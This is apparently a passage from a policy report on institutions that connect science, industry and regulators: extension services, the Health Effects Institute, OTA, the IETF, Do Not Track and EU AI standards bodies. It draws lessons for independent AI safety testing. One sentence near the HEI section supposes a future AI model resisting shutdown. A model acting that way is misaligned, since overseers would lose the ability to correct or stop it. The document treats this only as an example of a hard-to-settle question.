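The Smith-Lever system has county agents across the whole country, including Texas, so the existence of a boundary organization cannot explain why one district acted and another did not. At most, differences in how actively people used extension could explain it. The places also differed in other ways. Stephenson explains the Upper Republican's rules without mentioning extension. In his account, irrigation arrived there late enough for hydrologists to be able to model the aquifer, whereas Texas had to design its first districts in the 1950s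 without that knowledge. The Nebraska district had clear legal powers and an adequate tax base. Local farmers owned most of the irrigated land, and they had no realistic hope of a canal bringing water from elsewhere.

Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a district that has already decided to regulate has good reason to look for modelers. The Texas districts did start building such ties once they saw the need. Cash's interviews are good evidence of how information traveled and why people believed it, but they cannot show how much water agricultural extension saved, because nobody can observe the same district without extension. Cash appropriately calls the study a "preliminary test" and claims success only in some parts of the region.

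### Whose problems reach the researchers

A service that listens to its users can end up listening to some far more than others. George McDowell, an agricultural economist at Virginia Tech, argues in *Land-Grant Universities and Extension into the 21st Century* that the general farm organizations and, in a more symbolic way, the US Department of Agriculture hold US extension "hostage". The largest of these organizations, the American Farm Bureau Federation, grew out of county associations that had sponsored the early agents. By 2001 only about 2% of Americans produced the country's food. For decades, official reports had urged extension to do more for everyone else, but most of its staff and money still went into passing technology to commercial farms.

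McDowell's evidence consists of history, summary statistics and case studies, including one of his own university. Paul Miller, a former county agent and land-grant university president who wrote the book's foreword, admits that the book is not based on a broad empirical study. The National Research Council had reached a similar but milder conclusion in 1996, finding that many if not most extension programs lacked broad support outside their traditional clientele.

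Defenders of extension can reply that Congress created it largely to help farmers, and that it has helped them. Estimates of the annual return on public spending on farm extension range from about 20% to 110%. That range is too wide to give much idea of the true figure, and the studies left out programs for people who do not farm. Still, the estimates suggest that the organized users got good value, which helps explain why they defended the arrangement.

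Extension services can come to favor large growers even if nobody takes control of them. *Agricultural Extension* (Anderson and Feder 2004) describes how this happens in public services around the world. An agent can meet only a small fraction of the farmers in an area and tends to choose those with more land and better equipment, who can offer some payment in kind and are likely to get visible results. These farmers also seek the agent out, because the same advice is worth more on a bigger farm. An AI testing body could likewise come to favor the developers that can spare engineers to work with it.

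### The rise and fall of Training and Visit

From the mid-1970s the World Bank promoted a standardized form of extension called Training and Visit in developing countries. It reached more than 50 countries between 1975 and 1998, according to *The Rise and Fall of Training and Visit Extension* (Anderson, Feder and Ganguly 2006), though Anderson and Feder had earlier put the number above 70. Specialists regularly trained village agents, who visited selected "contact farmers" on a fixed schedule. The contact farmers were supposed to pass the advice on to their neighbors, while the agents reported problems back to the researchers.

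Kenya adopted the system in 1982, starting in two districts and soon covering about 90% of its arable land. The World Bank's own evaluators later returned to households that researchers had surveyed in 1982 and 1990. *Agricultural Extension* (World Bank, 1999) reports that they found the system, as Kenya ran it, "ineffective, inefficient, and unsustainable". The plan called for agents to visit 10–15% of farmers every two weeks, or 20–30% every month. In practice, only 2% of all farmers and 7% of the contact farmers regularly met an agent in the field at least once a month. A lack of funds seriously disrupted field work for almost all of 1996, and 60% of the contact farmers noticed no change.

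Information had also largely failed to flow from farmers to researchers. Farmers wanted help with complicated practices, but the agents kept repeating simple messages, mostly about maize. This was a loss, because more than 80% of the farmers who knew about even the most complex practice had adopted it. The agents also favored better-off farmers, whose needs differed from those of the poor. The evaluators could not establish a positive return on the money.

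Bindlish and Evenson found very high returns to T&V extension in Kenya, and their results circulated widely. Gautam and Anderson later re-examined that finding in *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya* and urged more care about the quality of the data that the Bank used to support its policies. By then T&V had been running in Kenya for well over a decade.

Anderson and colleagues attribute the collapse of Training and Visit mainly to cost. The system needed a large permanent staff, which governments could not afford from their own budgets. Anderson and Feder explain why governments were reluctant to fund public extension in general. A harvest depends on rain, prices and credit as well as advice, so nobody can tell how much the agent contributed. Managers therefore counted staff and spending instead of results, which gave agents little reason to do the job well.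 Politicians also got more credit for a road or a bridge than for extension. When budgets shrank, most of the remaining money went to salaries and the field visits stopped. A body that prevents AI accidents would have similar trouble getting funded, since nobody could show which accidents it had prevented.

The structure of the US system avoided some of this. Its agents work for the same universities that do much of the research, although the National Research Council found that research and extension had drifted apart even there. In most developing countries, researchers belonged to separate institutes and cared more about their standing with other scientists than about extension agents' questions. A US county committee could also ask the college to replace a poor agent, whereas Kenyan farmers had little or no say. The Bank had exported the agents and the timetable without the arrangements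 that made agents answer to farmers. This mistake seems common. CGIAR, an international agricultural research network, concluded from a decade of studies that extension reforms often copy a "best practice" blueprint that does not suit local conditions.

### Advice that pays and advice that costs

Extension's main advantage over a periodic report is that agents stay in contact with farmers and researchers. A farmer can ask a follow-up question the next week, and a researcher can learn within a season that a recommendation does not work in sandy soil. Government testers who work inside or alongside AI labs could maintain similar contact, which would be useful because AI assessments can be out of date before they are published.

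But farmers usually want what the agent brings. *Republican River Basin NRDs*, a document on Nebraska's water districts, reports that irrigated corn yields in one district were about 25% higher than in the early 1980s, even though farmers applied less water. An AI lab may likewise welcome a tester who finds a security flaw it can fix before release, but it has much less reason to welcome one who says the product should not be released at all.

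The Upper Republican's irrigators accepted limits on their pumping, so they are a better guide to this harder case than farmers who only took good advice. The county agent had no power to impose the limits, but the district did, and it enforced them on every irrigator with meters and orders to stop pumping. Most of the water the irrigators saved stayed under their own land. The limits were fairly mild, since the board set them so that a careful farmer could still grow corn every year, and typically only 15–25% of wells had been pumping more than the next limit allowed. A lab that holds back a model could give up far more, and most of the benefit would go to people outside the company.

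## The Health Effects Institute and the Office of Technology Assessment

Irrigators in southwest Nebraska could base their arguments on one groundwater model because farmers, officials and scientists had all helped to make it. US car makers and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no shared research like this in the late 1970s, when they were fighting over limits on air pollution and neither trusted research that the other had paid for. In 1980 they began jointly funding the Health Effects Institute (HEI), a research body that still operates. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) as its bipartisan adviser in 1972 and stopped funding it in 1995.

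### Why the car makers agreed to pay

Terry Keating of the EPA traces HEI to the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1977 in a case study for the workshop report by Guston and colleagues. The amendments required the EPA's Administrator to ban any new vehicle or part that threatened public health, and required the industry to prove that its products did not. The car makers therefore needed research that the EPA would believe, but the EPA did not trust the industry's own studies. Charles Powers, then an executive at the engine maker Cummins, and Michael Walsh, who ran the EPA's office for vehicle pollution, persuaded the heads of the major car companies to support a joint institute.

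The EPA and the vehicle and engine industry each paid the Health Effects Institute about $3 million a year. The total stayed near $6 million for two decades, largely because the founding agreement had no provision for raising it. By 2000, according to the institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society* (2000), the EPA typically supplied half the money and 28 companies that made or sold vehicles and engines supplied the rest. Because the funding is split evenly, neither side can easily dismiss a finding as bought by the other.

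The EPA's Administrator and the main industry sponsors must both approve the members of HEI's board, who cannot be affiliated with any sponsor. Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor in the Watergate scandal, chaired the first board, and the presidents of Stanford University and Bell Labs sat on it. The board then appoints HEI's scientific committees without the sponsors' approval, according to HEI slides. Sponsors can suggest topics and comment on draft calls for proposals, but they have no say in which studies HEI funds or how it reviews them, and they cannot veto its findings. The funding comes up for renewal every five years, though, so an unhappy sponsor can still leave.

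HEI's research committee chooses the studies and supervises them closely, using contracts that let HEI shape a project's scope and auditing the data along the way. People who have picked a study and guided it for years are poorly placed to judge it, so HEI has a separate review committee that takes no part in that work. The review committee sends the finished report to outside experts and writes a commentary on its weaknesses and its relevance to regulation. HEI publishes the commentary with the study, whatever the result. The Health Effects Institute's *Strategic Research Plan 2025–2030* (2025) forbids HEI from taking or recommending policy positions.

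Environmental groups can suggest research topics and sit on advisory panels, but they do not approve the board, so HEI has only two principals.

### Reanalyzing the Six Cities study

HEI's best-known project re-examined two studies of fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometers across and come largely from burning fuel. The Harvard Six Cities Study followed 8,111 adults for 14 to 16 years, starting in the mid-1970s. The American Cancer Society (ACS) study covered 552,138 adults in 154 cities from 1982 to 1989. Both found higher death rates in more polluted cities, and in 1997 the EPA relied partly on them to set its first limits on fine particles.

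Industry groups and members of Congress questioned whether the studies were reliable. Some scientists suspected that the researchers had not fully accounted for smoking, secondhand smoke or lack of exercise, any of which might explain the extra deaths. Others objected that the pollution measurements covered too few years to show the effects of long-term exposure. Critics wanted the raw data, and some argued that anything produced with federal money should be public. But the researchers had promised participants confidentiality, and their supporters said the researchers and their institutions also had intellectual property rights in the data.

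In April 1997 James Ware, a dean at Harvard's School of Public Health, asked HEI to organize a reanalysis and offered it access to the Six Cities data. The ACS later made a similar offer. HEI's board appointed nine experts to oversee the work. It excluded anyone who had been involved in either study, but it did not automatically reject people who had spoken publicly about the new limits. Thirteen teams applied to do the reanalysis. The experts checked them for conflicts of interest on either side, such as close ties to Harvard, involvement in the EPA's review of the science, or research meant to support a position on the limits. They chose a Canadian team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa.

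In March 1998 HEI, its experts, the original researchers and Krewski's team signed a memorandum on who could use the data and how:

- The original researchers and their institutions kept ownership of the original data. Krewski's team owned whatever new data it produced.
- The team had to work in a dedicated, secure computing facility and return or dispose of all its copies at the end.
- HEI could show the new data to its reviewers under confidentiality agreements.
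- Neither HEI nor the team could knowingly give the original data to anyone else without the original researchers' written consent.
- The original researchers could publish comments on the results, but they did none of the reanalysis.

HEI promised to make everything else public, including the methods and all the results. The critics got a second team that neither side had picked and a full account of its work, but not the data.

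The team audited a sample of the data and found a few errors in how the researchers had coded or included participants, none of which materially changed the results. It could not audit the ACS study's pollution data, so it compiled its own from historical records and got essentially the same results. When it repeated the original calculations, its results were very close to the published numbers.

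| Study | Difference in fine particles between the most and least polluted cities | Increase in risk of death, original | Increase in risk of death, reanalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Cities | 18.6 micrograms per cubic meter | 26% | 28% |
| ACS | 24.5 micrograms per cubic meter | 17% | 18% |

Krewski's team then tested whether the link held when they analyzed the data differently. Adding exercise, lung function and marital status made no material difference. The link in the Six Cities data weakened substantially when the team allowed for the overall fall in particle levels during the period, but remained statistically significant. In the ACS data, the link weakened when the team included sulfur dioxide, a gas that comes mainly from burning coal and oil, or allowed for similarities between neighboring cities. It also tended to be stronger among people who had not finished high school, which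 nobody had shown before.

So the critics' explanations did not account for the extra deaths, but the team could not attribute all of them to fine particles either. It concluded that more than one pollutant might be responsible. HEI's reviewers agreed and added that no single study of this kind can prove cause and effect.

### What the reanalysis settled

The reanalysis came out in July 2000, too late to inform the 1997 limits. HEI had timed it for the EPA's next review, and the EPA has since tightened its limits on fine particles in 2006, 2012 and 2024. Many other studies contributed to those decisions. HEI funded a longer follow-up of the ACS participants, which DieselNet describes as covering 18 years and 116 cities. The EPA's most recent scientific assessments of the main air pollutants cite 38 HEI reports.

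The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) presents the project as a model for evaluating science that bears on policy. HEI is judging its own work, but it has a good argument, because it confirmed the findings while companies that might have gained from a different answer were funding half of its budget. The project is weaker evidence that HEI would resist pressure from the EPA, since the result suited the EPA.

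The argument over private data continued after the reanalysis. Opponents still called the Six Cities work "secret science", and Scott Pruitt, who led the EPA in 2017 and 2018, proposed restricting the agency's use of studies whose data outsiders could not inspect. The EPA adopted a version of the rule in January 2021, but a court threw it out within weeks. Harvard researchers meanwhile tested the finding again on Medicare records, a larger and more accessible dataset. They found that fine particles raised death rates even below the legal limits, according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

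A government can also accept a finding but give it less weight. Feldscher (2026) reports in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution* that the EPA will stop calculating the economic value of better health when it sets limits on air pollution. HEI can establish how many people a pollutant harms, but it can't influence whether the EPA assigns a monetary value to that harm.

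### Slow work and shrinking funds

In 1993 the National Academy of Sciences judged HEI's research to be high in quality but lacking in relevance and timeliness. In Cash and Clark's terms, it was credible but not salient enough. The Academy advised HEI to study a wider range of questions, improve relations with its sponsors, seek funding outside the car industry, and put less emphasis on keeping its funding balanced. HEI then broadened its board and sponsorship, studied sources of pollution other than vehicles, and began reanalyzing existing data. It kept balanced funding for its core program, which was sensible because that balance is much of the reason either side believes its research.

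HEI's reviewers can also miss things. In 2002, researchers at Johns Hopkins University and Health Canada found problems in a statistical model that most studies of daily pollution and deaths had used, including a large one that HEI had funded. HEI published revised analyses with new commentaries, and these still found an effect on deaths, though a smaller one.

The Health Effects Institute has also had difficulty staying out of policy. In February 2024 it posted a notice headlined "Robust scientific evidence supports EPA's new air quality standard". A car maker that opposed the standard could reasonably have read that as taking a side.

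Money is now the more serious worry. The EPA says it gave HEI $25 million for the five years from April 2015. The grant that began in September 2025 is worth $15 million over five years, according to HigherGov, a website that republishes federal award records. That is $3 million a year, the same as in HEI's early days, but a dollar now buys about a quarter of what it did in 1980.

HEI has also been spending more than it takes in. ProPublica's *Health Effects Institute* puts its revenue for the 2024 financial year at $13 million and its expenses at $15.2 million. 990finder's *Health Effects Institute* shows a similar gap in the year to June 2025, which left HEI with net assets of $5.9 million. Two or three more years of similar deficits would use up those assets.

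The EPA was still a sponsor in 2025, along with 19 makers of vehicles and engines. But E&E News' *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* reported that the agency was breaking up its own research office that year, and *The President's 2027 Budget* asked Congress to cut the agency's funding by 52%. HEI has other programs with separate sponsors, including oil companies and foundations. These could keep the institute open if the EPA left, but industry alone would then fund the core program, and the EPA refused to trust industry-funded research in the 1970s.

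### How Congress closed its own adviser

OTA advised Congress on subjects from missile defense to lie detectors. Six senators and six representatives sat on its board, split evenly between Democrats and Republicans, and congressional committees requested most of its studies. For each study, OTA assembled a panel of experts and interested parties to criticize drafts, but OTA's staff wrote the report and took responsibility for it.

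OTA's reports usually set out several policies and the likely consequences of each without recommending one, so a Democrat and a Republican could cite the same report to support different bills. Some of its work mattered. In 1983 OTA found little scientific support for using lie detectors to screen employees, and in 1988 Congress banned most private employers from doing so.

In November 1994, Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years, after promising to shrink government, starting with Congress itself. OTA cost about $22 million a year. Amo Houghton, a Republican representative from New York, led an effort to save it, and the House narrowly voted to keep a smaller version. The Senate did not agree, and OTA closed in September 1995. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it legally still exists, but it has no money or staff.

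Guston and colleagues attribute the closure mainly to budget symbolism, calling OTA a "sacrifice to the agenda of fiscal discipline". This explains the timing well. The savings were trivial next to a federal budget of about $1.5 trillion, but abolishing an agency showed voters that Congress was willing to cut its own spending. Budget symbolism does not explain why Congress chose OTA, however. The Congressional Research Service, which also advises Congress, survived. So did the much larger General Accounting Office, which audits federal spending, although Congress cut its budget by about a quarter.

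Critics also complained that OTA was slow. A full study often took a year and a half or more, while a Congress lasts two years, so a committee could vote on a bill before the report arrived. But OTA had been slow for two decades, and Congress had kept funding it. Some Republicans also remembered OTA's skeptical reports on President Reagan's missile defense program, though others in the party voted to save the agency.

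I think OTA was the agency Congress closed mainly because it lacked defenders. The Research Service answers questions from every member's office, often within days, so closing it would have inconvenienced all of them. OTA mostly served committees and their senior members, and the Republican takeover had just replaced every committee chair. Companies and advocacy groups had no strong reason to lobby for an office that declined to take their side. OTA was also slow, so few members had recently received anything from it that they would miss.

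OTA's balanced board protected it from charges of bias but not from abolition, because Congress as a whole funded it and a majority could vote to end it. HEI's sponsors, the car makers and the EPA, have separate budgets, so neither can close the institute by a vote. HEI gives the car makers research that their regulator will accept, and it gives the EPA evidence that the industry finds harder to attack.

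### What an HEI for AI would need

HEI's method suits disputes, including some about AI, that a second team can settle with the same data. For example, if a developer reports that its model gives an untrained person little help in making a pathogen, an independent team could audit a sample of the test records, score the answers again and check whether the conclusion survives other reasonable ways of testing. Reanalysis would help much less in predicting whether a far more capable future model would resist being shut down, because no existing data could settle that question. Reanalysis also cannot establish how much risk the public should accept.

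HEI mostly studies pollution that many companies produce, so a bad result rarely singles out one sponsor. A safety test usually concerns one developer's model, and rivals funding the same institute might be glad to see that model fail. An AI institute could begin with questions that affect all its sponsors, such as whether a widely used test measures what it is meant to measure. It would eventually have to examine individual models, though, because those are what developers release.

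The car makers joined the Health Effects Institute because the law threatened to ban their products. The US Congress has not made AI developers prove that their models are safe before release. A developer that disliked a joint institute could keep funding its own research or rely on a body funded only by AI companies, such as the Frontier Model Forum. A government could change this without writing detailed technical rules. It could require evidence of safety from a source it trusts, as the 1977 amendments in effect did, and leave the companies to help create that source. But the threat has to last, because companies have less reason to pay their half of the funding if regulators stop using the research.

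Data would be harder to obtain than in the Six Cities case. Harvard and the ACS held the disputed data and offered it to HEI, partly because a successful reanalysis would vindicate them. An AI developer holds the evidence about its own product and will not volunteer it if it expects an embarrassing result. The institute would need a right to specified records, written into its founding agreement or into law, so that a developer could not choose which disputes the institute could investigate. Most of the 1998 terms would still be useful, including the secure facility, the confidential reviewers and the developer's right to publish a reply. The team would probably be safer examining models on the developer's premises than taking copies away, since a stolen model could do far more damage than stolen death records.

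The memorandum was signed eleven months after Ware's letter, and the results came more than two years after that. The delay did limited harm because people were still breathing much the same pollution in 2000. A developer may replace an AI model within months, so an institute would have to agree on the data terms, approve several teams and set up secure facilities before knowing which model the next dispute would involve.

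## Technical standards bodies, from the internet to AI

Car makers paid for the Health Effects Institute because they faced a law that could ban their products, but technology companies join standards bodies without such a threat. Their engineers work with competitors' engineers, sometimes for years, to agree on a common specification for something like email or a charging cable.

### Why rivals agree on standards

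A company whose phones could not connect to other companies' Wi-Fi routers would sell few phones. Each manufacturer gains by using the same standard as everyone else, so once most of the market has settled on one, nobody has to enforce it. Economists call this a coordination problem. Companies may still fight over whose design becomes the standard, because the winner gets a head start and perhaps patent royalties. From 2006 to 2008, Sony and Toshiba backed incompatible high-definition discs, and many customers waited to see who would win. But the loser usually does better by switching than by holding out, and Toshiba eventually abandoned its format.

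AI developers have solved at least one coordination problem themselves. In November 2024, Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI models to outside data and tools. Its rivals OpenAI and Google both adopted it voluntarily within about six months.

Safety standards are often different because a developer can gain by breaking them. Suppose all frontier developers agree to spend two months testing each new model before release. A developer that skips the tests gets to market two months earlier, and its customers may never notice. Such an agreement needs someone to check on the members and punish those that cheat.

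Buyers can sometimes pressure companies to meet a standard. US retailers and building inspectors expect electrical goods to carry the mark of a testing laboratory such as UL, so manufacturers seek the mark even where no law requires it. UL began in the 1890s with insurers' support. Banks and government departments could put similar pressure on AI developers if there were a mark they trusted.

### The Internet Engineering Task Force

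The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) has written the internet's basic technical standards since 1986. It has no formal members, and anyone can join a working group's mailing list for free. People take part as individuals rather than company delegates, though their employers usually pay for their time. Large technology companies still have a lot of influence because they can afford to send many skilled engineers.

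The IETF avoids formal votes, which a company could win by sending more staff. Its motto, from a 1992 talk by the computer scientist David Clark, is "rough consensus and running code". A working group has rough consensus when it has dealt with every serious objection, even if some objectors remain unhappy. Chairs sometimes ask participants to hum for or against a proposal to gauge support without counting votes. The engineer Pete Resnick explained in a 2014 guide that a hundred supporters may not amount to rough consensus if five opponents have found a flaw that nobody has answered.

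The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) settles many arguments with running code. Before a specification can reach the IETF's highest grade, at least two teams must build it independently and show that their versions work together. AI testing could borrow this rule. If two laboratories follow the same written test on the same model and get different results, the test is not ready to become a standard.

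The IETF also requires participants to disclose any patent owned by them or their employer that they know covers their own contribution. It does not judge whether the patent is valid or insist on a free license, but the working group can then choose a different design. Without this rule, a company could steer a standard toward its own invention and later charge everyone who uses it.

Political questions are harder for the IETF. Polan, who attended one of its meetings for a doctoral dissertation, writes that its norms discourage working groups from discussing policy or business. Polan also writes that the IETF came to treat privacy as its concern after Edward Snowden exposed mass surveillance in 2013. The following year, the IETF declared pervasive monitoring a technical attack that its protocols should resist where possible.

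Some banks wanted the new version of the web's main encryption protocol to keep an older method that let them inspect traffic inside their own networks. The IETF working group refused. In 2018 ETSI, a European standards body, published a variant that allowed such inspection. The IETF controlled only its own standard, so it could not stop the feature's supporters from going to another body.

### How open-source projects let companies in

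Open-source programmers publish their code for anyone to use and change. In the 1990s many of them distrusted software companies, which made money by keeping code secret. But companies increasingly wanted to use open-source programs, and they had money and engineers to offer. In *Boundary Organizations*, O'Mahony and Bechky (2008) used interviews and field observation to study how four open-source projects came to work with such companies.

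They found that nonprofit foundations could act as boundary organizations between the two sides. The foundations gave companies a legal body to deal with and let the programmers keep control of their projects, through arrangements for membership, ownership, governance and production. The rules of two well-known foundations, Apache (web servers) and GNOME (a desktop for Linux computers), show how such arrangements work:

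| Area | What a company can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Pay employees to take part as individuals | Keep an employee's standing in the project when that person leaves |
| Ownership | Use the code freely | Own the project's name, or take back code it has contributed |
| Governance | Join GNOME's advisory board | Fill more than 40% of the seats on GNOME's governing board |
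| Production | Pay programmers to write the features it needs | Make the project accept them |

All four projects managed to collaborate, so they cannot show how often such foundations fail. The legal form also does not guarantee independence. The Linux Foundation, which supports many of the most widely used open-source projects, gives its largest corporate sponsors seats on its board. In 2016 it ended individual members' right to elect directors.

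Open-source programmers also have a protection that an AI safety body would lack. Anyone unhappy with how a project is run can legally copy its code and start a rival version, so a company that took over the foundation might keep the project's name but lose its programmers. Frontier developers mostly keep their best models private, so a safety body that fell out with them could not copy those models.

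### How Do Not Track fell apart

In 2011 the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets the standards for web pages, took on a problem that was only partly technical. Advertising companies were tracking people from site to site to work out what they might buy. Under a proposal called Do Not Track, a browser would send a short signal with each page request to indicate that the user did not want to be tracked. The site would then decide whether to comply.

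The US Federal Trade Commission had called for the industry to lead such a program, which persuaded the main browser makers to take it seriously. W3C formed a working group to specify the signal and define what a site had to do when it received one.

*The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking* (Tene and Hughes, 2014) counts 99 participants from 42 organizations by March 2014, plus seven invited experts. Large companies paid more than $68,000 to take part, and small companies and large nonprofits paid $7,900. The invited experts, including three privacy advocates and two academics, paid nothing. However, the advocates volunteered their time, while companies paid lawyers and lobbyists to attend. Several advertising associations joined alongside their member companies.

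The group could not agree on what "tracking" meant. At a workshop in April 2011, before the group existed, participants hummed to show which of three starting points they preferred: all tracking, tracking for targeted advertising only, or a broad definition with some exceptions. They split about evenly. One participant later complained that people were using hums to settle a question with "billions of dollars at stake".

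In May 2012 Microsoft announced that its next browser would send the signal by default. The signal could then have covered a large part of the web even though most users had never chosen to send it, and advertisers could argue that it did not express anyone's wishes. Tene and Hughes think this decision alone may have doomed an already stagnant process.

Mayer (2013), a Stanford graduate student and an invited expert, told the group in June 2013 that it had held 10 meetings and 78 conference calls and exchanged 7,148 emails. The group was 18 months behind schedule and still disagreed about what information websites could collect, keep and use.

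In July the group's chairs had to choose a draft to work from. The Digital Advertising Alliance, which represented the main advertising associations, wanted to limit how long companies could keep the addresses of the pages a person had visited. Its proposal would still have let companies record a person's presumed interests, such as travel, according to Perkins Coie's *An Uncertain Future for Do Not Track* (2013). The chairs rejected the proposal and kept their own draft.

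Mayer resigned at the end of July. Peter Swire, the co-chair who had tried hardest to force a decision, left in August for a presidential panel on intelligence. In September the advertisers withdrew too. In their letter, Mastria (2013) complained that the group had still not defined tracking or the harm it was trying to prevent, and accused Swire of abandoning W3C's procedures. Swire (2013) replied the same day that the chairs had explained their decision in about 40 pages and that people who lose on substance often blame procedure. He no longer saw any workable path to a standard that both sides would actively support.

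The group carried on without them and eventually defined tracking. *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)* (Fielding and Singer, 2019) defines it as collecting data on what a person does across several "contexts" and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. All the sites that one company controls count as a single context, so a company with many popular sites could learn a great deal about its users without "tracking" them. When the group asked for comments on its definition in 2014, many advertising representatives objected that it favored large internet publishers (Smith, 2014).

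By 2018 all the major browsers could send the Do Not Track signal, according to W3C's *Do Not Track and the GDPR* (2018), but few sites changed their behavior in response, and the final specification did not require them to. A separate document, *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), set out practices that a site could claim to follow. W3C closed the group in January 2019 because adoption "has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

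### A dispute that engineers could not settle

Browsers sent the signal and sites could read it. But some privacy advocates thought that merely collecting data about a visit was wrong, while advertisers thought they had a right to use it. The IETF's test of running code can't settle that disagreement, because two programs can exchange a signal perfectly whether or not the site may keep a record of the visit.

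The factual arguments divided people along the same lines. A Yahoo representative argued that scrambling the codes that identify users was enough to separate the data from real people. Mayer and Edward Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, replied that the data was still personal if someone could reverse the process. An expert panel could in principle have tested how easily the scrambling could be reversed, but it could not have decided how small the chance of reversal had to be before a company could keep the data.

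Advertisers also had less reason than privacy advocates to finish, because they could go on tracking people as before while the Do Not Track group argued. By contrast, companies that fail to agree on a Wi-Fi standard all lose sales. Mayer thought the advertising groups had sent so many people mainly to block any agreement they disliked. Some industry participants told Tene and Hughes that they worried more about their competitors than about the privacy advocates, but even a divided industry could block an agreement, because the group worked by consensus and the chairs had no clear authority to overrule anyone.

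Tene and Hughes relied on only six interviewees, and much of their account comes from Mayer. But the letters and notices from 2013 and 2019 confirm the main events, and the advertisers also wrote in their letter that the basic questions were still open after two years.

The process had lacked a political decision on the question of values, and California's elected politicians later made one. In 2020 a group of publishers, browser makers and privacy organizations introduced Global Privacy Control, a similar signal that tells a site not to sell or share the user's data. California's privacy law already gave people the right to refuse such sales, so the engineers only had to provide a way for users to express their choice. The state treated the signal as a valid way to use that right, and in 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case that accused it of, among other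 things, ignoring the signal.

### Europe's committee for AI standards

The European Union followed roughly that order with its AI Act of 2024. The Act sets broad requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that sort job applications or control medical devices. For example, the systems must be accurate and secure, and people must be able to oversee them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked two private standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the technical details. The two bodies gave the job to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021.

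If the Commission approves a finished standard, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal. Regulators must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Companies can comply another way, but then they have to prove that their approach works. This gives companies a reason to follow a safety standard they might otherwise skip.

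The standards are very late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records two missed deadlines. The EU then postponed the rules that the standards were meant to support, citing their absence as one reason.

| | Original date | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for high-risk systems | April 2025, later August 2025 | One published in October 2026, on quality management; the rest still in development |
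| Rules for high-risk uses such as hiring | August 2026 | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices | August 2027 | Postponed to August 2028 |

In *What happened*, Adam Leon Smith attributes part of the delay to the complexity of the standards, the novelty of some of the Act's requirements, and the need for consensus in one of the largest and most diverse European standards committees in memory.

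The committee could not simply copy existing standards either. In its February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission explains that it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, because the standard and the Act were based on fundamentally different ideas of risk. Roughly, the standard helps an organization manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A technical document again involved a question of values, but this time the law had already answered it and the Commission could enforce the answer.

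In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) asked the committee to let a small group of its active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, so that the standards would be ready by the end of 2026. They had published one standard by October and seemed unlikely to meet that target in full. Handing the drafts to a few people was probably the quickest way to finish, but it gave the rest of the committee less say.

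### Who sits on JTC 21

Outsiders cannot easily find out whom the committee's experts work for, because even its internal platform lists only the national standards body that appointed each expert. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, looked into 143 members and found that 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites the committee's own questionnaire of March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Part of the difference may come from self-employed consultants, whom one count could treat as corporate and the other as independent, but outsiders cannot check this.

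The EU pays for some civil society groups to take part in standards work. The European consumer association ANEC gets an average of €1.37 million a year, and the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) gets €366,000. These sums cover every subject, not only AI. ANEC has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups, and ETUC leads a task group on making the committee more inclusive. Even so, the Commission acknowledges that such organizations struggle with the length and cost of the process and with a lack of expertise in standards.

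The national standards bodies hold the final vote, so a consumer group can argue about a draft for years and still need enough of them to agree with it. Like the environmental groups that advise the Health Effects Institute, consumer groups participate in the work but cannot veto it.

Confidentiality makes it harder for them to rally outside support. CEN and CENELEC do not release working documents before a draft is finished and open to public comment. Even ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which is meant to inform outsiders, has to refer readers to their national standards body for details of the drafts.

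Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman, arguing that the Commission should publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, as it would for its own expert groups. The Commission replied that its conflict-of-interest rules for those groups would exclude the AI companies whose expertise the committee needs. It also said that releasing preparatory documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards.

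The first point is a fair argument against banning company experts, but not against naming their employers. The IETF publishes its drafts and mailing lists, and companies still send their engineers. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The faster code of practice

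The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind that frontier developers build, and the EU used a different method for these. The Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the drafting of a code of practice. Work began in September 2024, and about 1,000 people from companies, universities, governments and civil society took part. The experts published three drafts for comment, then the final text in July 2025. The process took only ten months, though it missed the legal deadline by about ten weeks.

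The experts were faster largely because they wrote the text themselves and had to listen to the participants but did not need their consent. Tene and Hughes had identified the lack of a drafter with that power as one of the Do Not Track group's main problems. In privacy talks run by US regulators, the regulator wrote the text whatever the participants said, whereas W3C's chairs had no clear authority to impose a compromise. The AI developers also had little to gain from stalling, because the Act's obligations for their models were due to apply in August 2025 with or without a code. If the code had failed, the Commission could have written common rules itself.

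The experts also had an easier task than JTC 21. Their code applies to a few companies and mostly describes how those companies should manage risk. JTC 21's standards have to work for thousands of products, and the Commission checks whether their tests are reproducible. Civil society groups complained about the code too, including that the largest developers got separate workshops with the experts.

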